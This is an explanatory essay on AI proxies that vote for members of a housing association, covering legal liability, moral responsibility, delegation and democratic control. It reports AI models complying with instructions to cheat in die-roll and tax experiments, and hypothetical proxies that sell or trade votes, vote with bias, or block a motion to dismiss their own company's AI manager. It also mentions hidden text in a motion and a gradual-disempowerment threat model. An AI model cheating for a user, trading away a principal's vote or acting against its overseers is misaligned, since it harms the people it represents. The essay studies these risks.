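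She could also claim that the provider was negligent. The law firm FKKS expects negligence to become a major basis for claims about AI agents, because courts can consider how a company tested and monitored its software and responded to problems. Ana might argue that a proxy able to vote on selling the building should have asked her first. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled against businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

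A claim for breach of fiduciary duty would be stronger, because a court can order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profit even if the client lost nothing. Investment advisers who vote for clients owe this duty. A company that only supplies software usually doesn't, though it might if it had undertaken to represent Ana.

The model's developer usually has no contract with Ana. The developer could argue that the provider chose the model, wrote its instructions and should have tested the result. AB316 doesn't prevent that argument. FKKS expects many early disputes to be between businesses trying to pass the cost to one another.

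The association owes its members a properly run ballot, and it would normally be liable if its secretary miscounted the votes. But accepting a vote that arrived from Ana's account in the correct form isn't obviously a mistake. Members who complain will usually want the association to change the result rather than pay compensation.

### What Europe's new product rules cover

The European Union directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If the underlying model is defective, its developer can also be liable as the maker of a component, and an injured person can claim the full amount from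 either company.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new directive covers only products that reach the market or come into use after 9 December 2026, and rules from 1985 still cover earlier ones. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so a volunteer who published such a voting proxy would normally not be liable under it.

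A provider can't use its terms of service to exclude liability, and it can't reduce what it owes because a hacker exploited a weakness in its defective product. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, the court must presume them once the claimant shows they are likely, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption.

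None of this helps someone who has only lost a vote. The directive covers just three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

According to the directive's introduction, purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Ana therefore couldn't use the directive to recover the levy.

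Rain damage to a flat is covered, however, so the owners of the top-floor flats could have a claim if the 60 faulty proxies defeated the levy and the roof then leaked. They would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court might well decide that a proxy is not unsafe merely because it votes the wrong way.

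The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, but it left each country to decide what damage to compensate, so it probably would not have helped people who had only lost a vote. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

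### Correcting the vote or the result

Since compensation is hard to get, Ana will often do better to have her vote corrected or the result set aside. Correcting the vote is easiest while the ballot is open, if the association lets members change their votes. After that, courts may go by the recorded vote, even if the voter wanted something else. Laster accepted that T. Rowe had opposed the Dell merger but still treated its vote as a yes.

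German law is more forgiving of mistakes. A member of an owners' association can contest her vote on some of the grounds for contesting a contract, including certain mistakes. But she can't simply change her mind, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that an owner can't withdraw a vote once the chair has received it. Even if she contests her vote successfully, the decision stands if it would have passed without her vote.

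In Delaware, a shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to determine the result of a company vote. The court can disregard invalid votes, but a vote isn't invalid merely because the shareholder's software chose badly.

LegiScan's *CA SB323* requires California homeowners' associations to use a secret ballot and follow set procedures for any levy that legally needs a vote. If a member proves that the association broke the election rules, a court "shall void" the result unless the association proves that the breach did not affect it, according to FindLaw. A member who wins can recover legal costs, and the court may fine the association up to $500 per violation. Members have one year to sue, normally counted from the announcement of the result, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code*.

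This burden of proof helps members, because a secret ballot makes it hard to prove what the result would otherwise have been. If the association improperly accepted one vote and the levy passed by 521 to 479, it can easily show that the vote made no difference. It probably can't show this if it improperly accepted 60 votes and the levy failed by 540 to 460.

But the member must first prove that the association broke the rules, and a fault in members' own software doesn't prove that. She would have a better case if the association had accepted votes in a form the law doesn't allow. California now lets associations hold secret ballots electronically, except on levies. An association that let AI proxies vote on the roof levy through its website would have broken the rules, even if every proxy had voted correctly.

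Voiding the result lets the members vote again, which may be all that most of them want, though it doesn't compensate anyone for a ruined flat.

### Five failures in the housing association

Who should answer for a wrong vote depends largely on how the proxy came to cast it.

| Failure | Likeliest to answer | Main claim | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Provider | Breach of contract | Little provable loss |
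| Stale preferences | Provider, if it promised reminders | Breach of contract | Ana didn't update her instruction |
| Hijacked account | Provider, if the thief can't be found | Negligent security | Ana may have shared her password |
| Biased model | Provider | Negligence | It may owe no duty to the flats' owners |
| Sold vote | Provider, if it took the money | Breach of fiduciary duty | It may not be a fiduciary |

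**Misread instruction.** Ana told the proxy to oppose the levy, and its record shows that it voted yes. Together, the instruction and the record are good evidence that the provider broke its promise. The provider might blame the association for wording the motion badly, with a double negative. Ana would gain more from a receipt that arrived in time for her to change the vote than from a lawsuit.

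**Stale preferences.** Two years ago Ana told her proxy to oppose any new charge. Her ceiling now leaks and she would vote yes, but the proxy follows the old instruction and votes no. Because it did what she asked, she has a weak claim against the provider unless it promised to check whether her views had changed. Even then, the provider could argue that she was partly at fault for not updating the instruction. Her claim would be much stronger if she had updated it and the software had restored the old version, as happened to T. Rowe.

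**Hijacked account.** If a thief steals Ana's password and votes with it, the thief is the obvious person to sue, but she may never find out who it was. The provider might be liable if poor security let the thief in. If she gave her password away, her claim would be weaker. ActuIA reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. An association could treat voting passwords the same way. Ana's best remedy is probably to have the vote struck out because it wasn't her act.

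The provider might also be liable to the company that runs the voting website. FKKS describes a March 2026 ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts. An American court temporarily blocked the agent, finding that it probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. Perplexity appealed.

**Biased model.** The 60 faulty proxies defeat the levy, and rain does $90,000 of damage to the top-floor flats. The owners of those flats have the clearest financial loss, but they would probably sue the association before the provider. A California association must normally repair the shared parts of a building even if its members reject a levy. Its board can also impose an emergency charge without a vote when the building is unsafe.

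The owners or the association might still try to recover some of the money from the provider. They would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care and should have foreseen the damage. Their case would be much stronger if the provider had found in its own tests that the model was biased against levies and had sold the proxy anyway.

Suppose a roofing contractor pays the provider $3,000 for 60 yes votes. If the provider had undertaken to represent the members whose votes it sold, a court could order it to hand over the money. The members wouldn't have to prove, as they usually would, that the votes changed the result or caused them a loss. A court might also cancel the votes. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that vote-buying is illegal if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders, and that courts may set aside other bought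 votes if the deal is unfair.

The claim is weaker if the proxy, on its own initiative, traded Ana's vote for a neighbour's vote on parking, because the provider made no profit to hand over. If Ana had allowed the proxy to bargain, she may also have authorised the trade.

### Could the AI itself pay?

Some writers would make the AI itself a legal person, able to own property, owe money and be sued, like a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most autonomous robots, as well as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. By 2020 the Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI.

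Brensing (2026) revives the idea for more advanced systems in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*. An AI would run an operating company with a limited purpose, inside a holding company that people control. Brensing argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, holding its developers or users responsible becomes a formality because they no longer make the decisions.

An AI needs assets before it can pay compensation, as Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh point out in a paper Brensing quotes. Suppose Ana's proxy belongs to an AI-run company with $5,000, and a court orders it to pay for the $90,000 of rain damage. The owners of the flats can collect at most $5,000. Brensing proposes making the holding company ultimately liable. But then a company controlled by people pays, and courts could get the same result without creating a new legal person if they held the provider liable.

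The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law might already let software run a limited liability company. Lynn LoPucki objected that such companies would help people evade responsibility. That objection is strong for voting proxies. The provider chooses the model, collects the fees and can correct the model's faults, but it would have less reason to correct them if it could move its liability to an AI-run company with almost no money.

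Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws deny personhood to the software but don't clearly prohibit a company run by software, because the company is already a legal person. So they would not fully prevent the evasion that worries LoPucki.

Insurance or a fund could pay compensation without making the AI a legal person. But ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, so Ana would still have to prove causation and damage. The EU's directive lets countries use compensation funds in some cases, such as when the liable company is insolvent, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

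A provider could instead promise a fixed payment, such as $50, for every vote that contradicts a recorded instruction. Ana then wouldn't have to show that the vote mattered or cost her money. If her proxy cast 20 votes a year and got 1 per cent of them wrong, the promise would cost the provider an average of $10 a year. The promise would work for an instruction like "vote no on the levy", but not for "keep my costs down", because Ana and the provider could disagree about which vote was wrong.

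## Is a person morally responsible for a vote an AI chose?

Ana's neighbours probably can't hold her legally liable for her proxy's vote for the repair levy. Those who opposed the levy may still blame her for that vote, and the law doesn't settle whether they would be right to.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that a machine can do harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. Users of an ordinary product have control because they know what it will do. If a burning candle sets fire to a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. In one of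 Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The maker could not have predicted what the lift would learn.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Blaming the programmers or the officer who sent it would be unfair, because a truly autonomous machine may make choices they didn't intend or predict. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be held responsible for what they do.

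Applied to Ana's vote, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is to blame for a vote only if she could control it and foresee it.
2. Ana did not choose the yes and could not have predicted it.
3. The provider did not choose it either, and could not predict what the model would make of Ana's notes and the wording of the motion.
4. The software is not something that people can meaningfully blame.
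5. So nobody is to blame.

The claims about control and foresight are weaker for a voting proxy than for the lift or the weapon. The model behind a proxy usually stays the same between updates, so the provider can test it on thousands of motions before selling it, although the proxy's notes on each user do change. Sparrow's weapon also acts on ends of its own, whereas Ana's proxy is supposed to pursue hers. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, whose users take responsibility for the risk that a shell lands in the wrong place.

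### Choosing to delegate

An obvious reply is that Ana chose to use the proxy. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a version of this reply by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Di Nucci sees no reason why hospital managers who would be responsible for dividing a budget between treatments themselves should escape responsibility by having a machine do it. Danaher objects that delegating a decision can be blameless even when the resulting decision is not.

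Ana can't foresee each vote, but she can foresee that some votes will be wrong and roughly how often. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But a driver who knows that her brakes fail one time in ten is to blame if they fail and she crashes, even though she couldn't have known which time it would be. Ana is careless in the same way if she lets a proxy with 62 per cent fidelity vote on expelling a neighbour. She does nothing wrong by letting one with 98 per cent fidelity vote on the gardening budget, even when it makes a mistake.

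The reply fails when the cause was something she had no reason to consider, such as invisible text in the motion, or when her app began voting without telling her. People also don't seem to condemn delegation in itself. In the experiments reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants generally thought it appropriate to let a language model decide, as long as this was done openly.

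### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

Several people can be responsible for the same vote. Danaher reports Sven Nyholm's view that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, much as they are for people they supervise. It also helps to specify which kind of responsibility is missing. A European Commission report on driverless vehicles, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes having someone to explain a harm, someone to blame for it, someone to pay for it, someone with a duty to prevent it, and people inclined to take responsibility.

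Everyone involved can help explain the vote. Ana can tell her neighbours what she asked the proxy to do, the provider can describe its tests, and the association can say why it accepted the vote. But each is to blame only for their own carelessness. If Ana and the provider were both careless, neither can use the other as an excuse, and if everyone took reasonable care, no one is to blame.

Daniel Tigard, another philosopher Danaher discusses, would deny that this leaves a gap, because it is a mistake to demand blame when nobody deserves it. That seems right for most wrong votes, which are accidents. Matthias similarly says that when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society bears the loss without looking for someone to blame.

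A person can also agree beforehand to answer for whatever a machine does, as a general might for a robot soldier. Ana could tell the other members to treat every vote by her proxy as her own. She would then owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology, for its votes, and could no longer blame the software. But her promise wouldn't make her guilty, just as a mother who offers to pay for a window her child broke isn't guilty of breaking it. If Ana only ticked a box under forty pages of terms, her promise means little, and holding her to it would raise Sparrow's worry about punishing people for what they couldn't control.

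### Can a gap be a good thing?

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Whoever makes such a choice may feel guilty whatever she does, and other people may blame her unfairly. Passing the choice to another person passes on the distress too, but a machine presumably feels none. Giving the choice to a machine relieves people only if nobody then traces it back to them.

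The levy could be a tragic choice if passing it would force a pensioner to sell her flat and rejecting it would leave a family under a leaking roof. But Ana can already avoid the choice by abstaining, and a ballot spreads the burden among 1,000 people. One of Danaher's examples of good delegation is two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. Both farmers accept the arbitrator, whereas Ana's neighbours never accepted her software. The argument therefore supports an association that openly agrees to let software settle a painful question more than it supports one member who quietly does so. It doesn't support delegating a vote on the gardening budget, because that choice isn't tragic.

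Danaher also acknowledges the danger of "agency laundering", in which a company hides its part in a decision behind complicated software. A provider that favoured certain roofing firms could hide this by calling every vote about roofs a hard choice.

How much a responsibility gap matters depends on the stakes. Sparrow considers it unacceptable in war because the families of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill and why. Few votes are that serious, but a member whom the association expels from her home could reasonably want the same kind of answer, and a voter who told her only that their software chose expulsion would not be giving one.

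### What is any voter responsible for?

Even a voter who fills in her own ballot rarely changes the result, so it isn't obvious what she is responsible for. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, describe the usual view that a winning voter caused the result only if her option won by one vote. The levy passed by 521 votes to 479, including Ana's mistaken yes vote, so on this view no member caused it to pass, although the votes together plainly did.

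In *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that every vote for the winning side contributes to its victory, even if that side had plenty of votes to spare, and that every vote against it works against that victory. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* takes a related approach, in which a voter can make a difference as part of a set of people. Any 501 of the yes votes are enough to pass the levy, but removing one of them leaves 500, which is too few. Every yes voter belongs to such a set. In *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, Berker denies that any single vote is ever decisive in a majority election with several voters.

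*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) accepts that votes beyond those needed to win contribute to the result, but doubts that this matters much morally. The doubt is reasonable, because if contributing were valuable in itself, people would have a reason to go to great trouble to vote for a good candidate who was certain to win anyway.

Another possibility is that voters are responsible for taking part. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, however little difference they make. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's absence would have changed almost nothing. Jason Brennan argued in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that nobody has to vote, but that people who do vote shouldn't join in harmful collective choices when they could easily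 abstain. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) argues that voters take part in exercising power over others, so they should consider more than the effect of their own vote.

Voters may also be morally responsible for what they endorse. *Democracy and Decision* (1993), which Sayre-McCord's co-author Geoffrey Brennan wrote with Loren Lomasky, compares voting to cheering at a match. Spectators cheer to show whose side they are on, not because they expect to change the score.

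Ana's yes is one of the 521 votes for the levy whether she or her software chose it, so her vote contributes to the result either way. But it would also contribute if a thief had cast it with her password, so contributing can't be enough to make her responsible.

If she knowingly set up the proxy, she is still responsible for joining in, because she meant to take part in the association's decisions and to let her software's vote help bind her neighbours. That doesn't make her a supporter of the levy, which she had told the proxy to oppose. She is responsible for adding an unchecked vote to a decision that affects other people. Jason Brennan's principle suggests that the proxy should abstain on a subject if she has no good reason to trust it there. She also still has duties to the other members. The proxy can read the surveyor's report for her, but she decides whether to tell it to consider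 neighbours who can't afford the levy or only her own costs.

When an AI votes for Ana, her endorsement is mostly missing. A yes vote she never saw shows nothing about what she stands for, though a general instruction does. If she tells the AI to "vote against any new charge", she expresses a view about charges, though not about this roof. She can also endorse a vote later by saying she is glad of it. The same is true of praise. If her proxy votes to build a wheelchair ramp and she finds out a year later, she deserves little credit for kindness.

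### Getting a result without asking for it

Some people may find it convenient not to endorse what their software does. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more through machines. In the first experiment, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and ten sixes would earn 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

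| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | Specified what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | about 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

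A second experiment found almost the same rates among people who had chosen to delegate. The lowest figure is partly due to the scoring, which counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In a tax task, participants declared their earnings, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of the money and machines slightly less, 82.9 per cent. There was no clear difference in the die task.

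The human and AI agents differed much more. Köbis and colleagues report that when told to cheat fully, people complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the AI models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to each user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

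Voting differs from reporting a die roll because there is no true answer to misreport. Ana can vote to save money without lying to anyone. Her vote also seldom earns her anything, whereas every false report of a six earns money. The experiments therefore don't show how many people would use a proxy to vote selfishly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a task closer to the levy, a game where a group must raise enough money together to avoid a loss, and found that people cooperated more, not less, when they delegated. Proxies that trade votes could lie by promising a yes and voting no, but Köbis and colleagues didn't test collusion or similar dealings.

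The effect of vague goals probably does carry over to voting. "Keep my costs down" might lead Ana's proxy to vote against the wheelchair ramp, without Ana ever having to say that she would rather save $40 than let a neighbour reach her own front door. This weakens the argument for a responsibility gap. Ana could have asked the proxy how it would vote on a ramp, so "I couldn't have known" is a poor excuse if she deliberately avoided finding out. Köbis and colleagues recommend against designs that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

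### Blaming whoever pressed "approve"

The opposite mistake is to blame a person who had little real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

After part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports emphasised human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so they judged it from a tank that stayed full throughout. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off when ice blocked its speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standards as long as it gives the pilot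 a set amount of time to take over, even if the pilot then fails.

An approval button can protect voting software in the same way. Imagine that Ana owns shares in dozens of companies and her proxy sends her 600 draft votes one spring. Reading them at five minutes each would take 50 hours, so she spends five seconds on each and finishes in 50 minutes. If 2 per cent of the drafts are wrong and she catches mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, she stops one or two of the 12. The provider can then show that she approved the others.

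Ana knew that she wasn't reading the drafts, so she is partly responsible. But she made one careless decision, to approve everything, rather than ten bad decisions about ten companies. The provider chose how many drafts to send at once and what each one showed, so it deserves much of the blame for a check that could hardly have worked.

An employee with the same task has less choice. The specialist at T. Rowe Price who did not check the Dell vote once more was less at fault than the system, which could restore the wrong vote without warning anyone.

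Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A provider's records could help Ana in the same way, if they show how many drafts she received and how long each was on her screen.

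Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, she can also leave most of the votes alone. If she picks the 20 she cares about most and has the proxy abstain on the other 580, she can spend five minutes reading each of the 20 and finish in under two hours. She would then fairly be to blame for a bad vote among those 20.

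## Do people stay in control when they delegate votes to AI?

Ana can keep a fair amount of control over her own votes by casting the important ones herself and checking some of the rest. It is harder to say whether she and her neighbours would still control their association if hundreds of them delegated, and the same doubt applies to companies and countries.

### How sensible handovers add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. In their account, governments and markets serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reason to educate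 them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

Some oil states suggest what might happen when a government depends less on its citizens. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' cooperation less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many more governments would be in that position. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would find it harder to understand or influence the result.

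This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because each step can be sensible. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers saves money, and a ministry that automates permits issues them faster. Those that hold back fall behind their competitors.

The paper makes an argument about incentives. It proposes ways to measure the loss of influence but doesn't measure it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that has held so far. A bigger doubt is whether democracy must weaken when a government needs its citizens less. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

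The same mechanism could work on a small scale in Ana's association. Suppose a ballot is valid only if 250 of the 1,000 members vote. The committee then has to explain the levy well enough for 250 people to bother to vote. If 400 members have proxies that vote on everything, the committee can reach the quorum without explaining anything. It still needs the members' money and some volunteers, so it can't ignore them as easily as an oil state can ignore its citizens.

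### Why votes are a special case

When people hand other decisions to AI, they can often reverse that choice by voting. If a town lets software assign school places and parents hate the results, they can elect a council that scraps it. In their AI Frontiers essay, Schneier and Sanders argue that a world in which AI made many decisions would not be very alien, because people already let a "faceless machine" of institutions run much of their lives. But they add that most people want to believe they can intervene when it matters, for instance by voting officials out or passing a ballot measure. Someone who lets AI vote for her has delegated part of that power to intervene.

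Suppose the association hires a company whose AI manages the building, and 600 members use voting proxies from the same company. A motion to dismiss the manager has the support of 560 members, 336 of whom use those proxies. If the proxies wrongly vote no for a fifth of the 336, the motion loses 67 votes and fails with 493. This could happen without the company planning it, for example if its model gives too much weight to the manager's own reports. A motion to stop accepting AI proxies could fail in the same way.

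Kulveit and colleagues include "AI delegates" among their possible remedies. If businesses and governments act at the speed of software, people who do everything themselves may have no say at all, and a delegate that represented them faithfully could help them keep up. But the researchers doubt that even direct democracy would protect people in the long run if AI-driven culture had changed what they wanted, and a faithful delegate would pass on those changed wishes.

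### What people learn by taking part

Delegating her vote can harm Ana even if the proxy votes exactly as she would have. Schneier and Sanders, following Aristotle, argue that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than having ready-made ones for software to discover, so citizens who leave all this to their proxies may end up without convictions of their own. They might also come to believe the software's version of their views, which could make those views more extreme. The essay suggests that people can safely lose some skills, such as driving a horse and buggy, but not the ability to run a democracy.

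The organisers of the Edge Esmeralda trial have a similar worry. Cosmos Institute distinguishes people's capacity to act from their autonomy, which includes the ability to form and revise their own judgments. An agent can increase its user's capacity to act while weakening her autonomy. She has a say in more decisions but reads fewer proposals, hears fewer opposing arguments and changes her mind less often.

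How much Ana loses by using a proxy depends on what it replaces. She may learn a lot at a meeting where a neighbour from the top floor explains why the roof can't wait, but she learns very little by skimming a form and ticking a box. She might even learn more by instructing a proxy than by filling in the form, since some of the Stanford students worked out their views while talking to their agents. But the agent had suggested the principles they adopted, so it is hard to tell whether it helped them recognise what they already believed or gave them new beliefs.

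*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* replies to Kulveit and colleagues that delegation may increase people's influence where hardly anyone votes. Most small investors in funds have little influence to lose, and an AI representative would give them some. It might also get them interested in the votes by explaining its unexpected choices and pointing out proposals on subjects they care about. The paper concedes that investors might instead hand everything over to the AI and become less able to judge for themselves.

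Both sides could be right about the same group. Suppose 300 of the association's 1,000 members vote, all without software. AI proxies then become available, and 400 of the non-voters and 50 of the voters let a proxy decide for them. Turnout rises from 300 to 700, but the number of people who consider the motions themselves falls from 300 to 250. If the proxies' explanations lead 60 of the 400 new voters to consider the motions themselves, that number rises to 310.

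Researchers could find out which effect is larger by giving proxies to randomly chosen members, following everyone for a year or two and then taking the proxies away. They would need to record what members know, whether they come to meetings and how well they vote without help, and to separate the results for members who used to vote from those for members who didn't. The Edge Esmeralda organisers hope to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents and ratified by people, and a mixture of the two. Fulay and his co-authors call for long-running pilots with fund managers. Neither proposal has produced results yet.

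Older experiments give mixed evidence on the related question of whether having a reason to vote makes people better informed. During Quebec's 2007 provincial election, Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks paid 121 students to complete two surveys, but half of them also had to vote to be paid. Those who had to vote learned little or nothing more than the others. In San Francisco's 2011 city election, however, Victoria Shineman found that people she had given an incentive to vote became better informed.

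### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading figures at several AI companies publicly argued about how much people should hand over to AI far more capable than themselves. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Her sources said these employees expect people to pass authority safely to superintelligent AI rather than struggle to keep it, and think this would often be the right choice.

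Mills also cited remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in February. Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over decisions often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

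Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that it was extremely common for people concerned with AI safety to expect a handover, though only some of them welcomed it.

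Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software. He thought some tasks might need limits too, such as using AI to build more powerful AI with little supervision.

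Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its original story, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

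These executives all have products to sell, and Castro suggests they may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric. Altman, too, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

### Is voting a task or a part of governing?

A voting proxy can fall on either side of Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing. If Ana has decided to oppose the levy and the proxy only submits her no vote, it is completing a task. If it decides for her, it is governing in a small way, because it is using her share of power over her neighbours. The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't help much, because crash statistics can show which driver is safer, but nothing comparable shows which vote on the levy is better.

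The distinction is also hard to apply to one member at a time. The members still govern the association if ten of them let a proxy use its own judgment, but if 900 do and their proxies all run on one model, that model's output largely determines what the association does. Each of those 900 may still think of her own proxy as doing a chore. A proper vote to accept such proxies would make the arrangement legitimate at the start but wouldn't guarantee that the members could undo it later.

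Pope Leo XIV put more weight on what the decision is about. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the main points of the Pope's speech to AI experts on 30 October. He said that some decisions must never be delegated, and that those affecting life, freedom or the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He wasn't discussing votes, but by this standard a proxy could decide on a gardening budget but not on whether a country goes to war. A vote to expel a member from her home is harder to place. An approval button isn't enough to meet the standard, because someone who approves 600 drafts in 50 minutes is not informed about them.

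The Pope called machines "tools, not persons" and warned that legal personhood for AI "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". Voting proxies could have a similar effect even without legal personhood, if a member were expelled and most of her neighbours could tell her only that their software had chosen how they voted.

### Is it enough to be able to withdraw?

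Ana's ability to switch her proxy off, which defenders of delegation can cite as a sufficient safeguard, helps only if she notices that something is wrong, can still judge the issue herself and has another way to vote.

Suppose members notice 30 per cent of their proxies' wrong votes in time, can work out how they want to vote in 60 per cent of those cases, and have another way to vote in 90 per cent of the cases that remain. Withdrawal then corrects 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16 per cent, of the wrong votes. In this invented example, noticing more errors would help most. Doubling the share that members notice would raise the result to 32 per cent, while giving every member another way to vote would raise it only to 18 per cent.

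A member who corrects her proxy's vote recovers only her own vote. In the earlier case, where 60 faulty proxies reduced support for the levy from 520 votes to 460, at least 41 of the 60 members would have to correct their votes for it to pass. If only 16 per cent did so, about ten votes would be corrected.

Members may not look for errors, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. Ana also has to know her own view to see that a vote contradicts it. If she stops following the association's affairs, she will find fewer mistakes, and she may conclude that the proxy has improved.

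Her judgment may also weaken if she doesn't use it, and there is some evidence of this from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI, but in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and spotting a growth is very different from deciding how to vote on a levy. Ana could probably still form an opinion about a leaking roof after years of delegating, but she might struggle with a dispute whose history only her proxy had followed.

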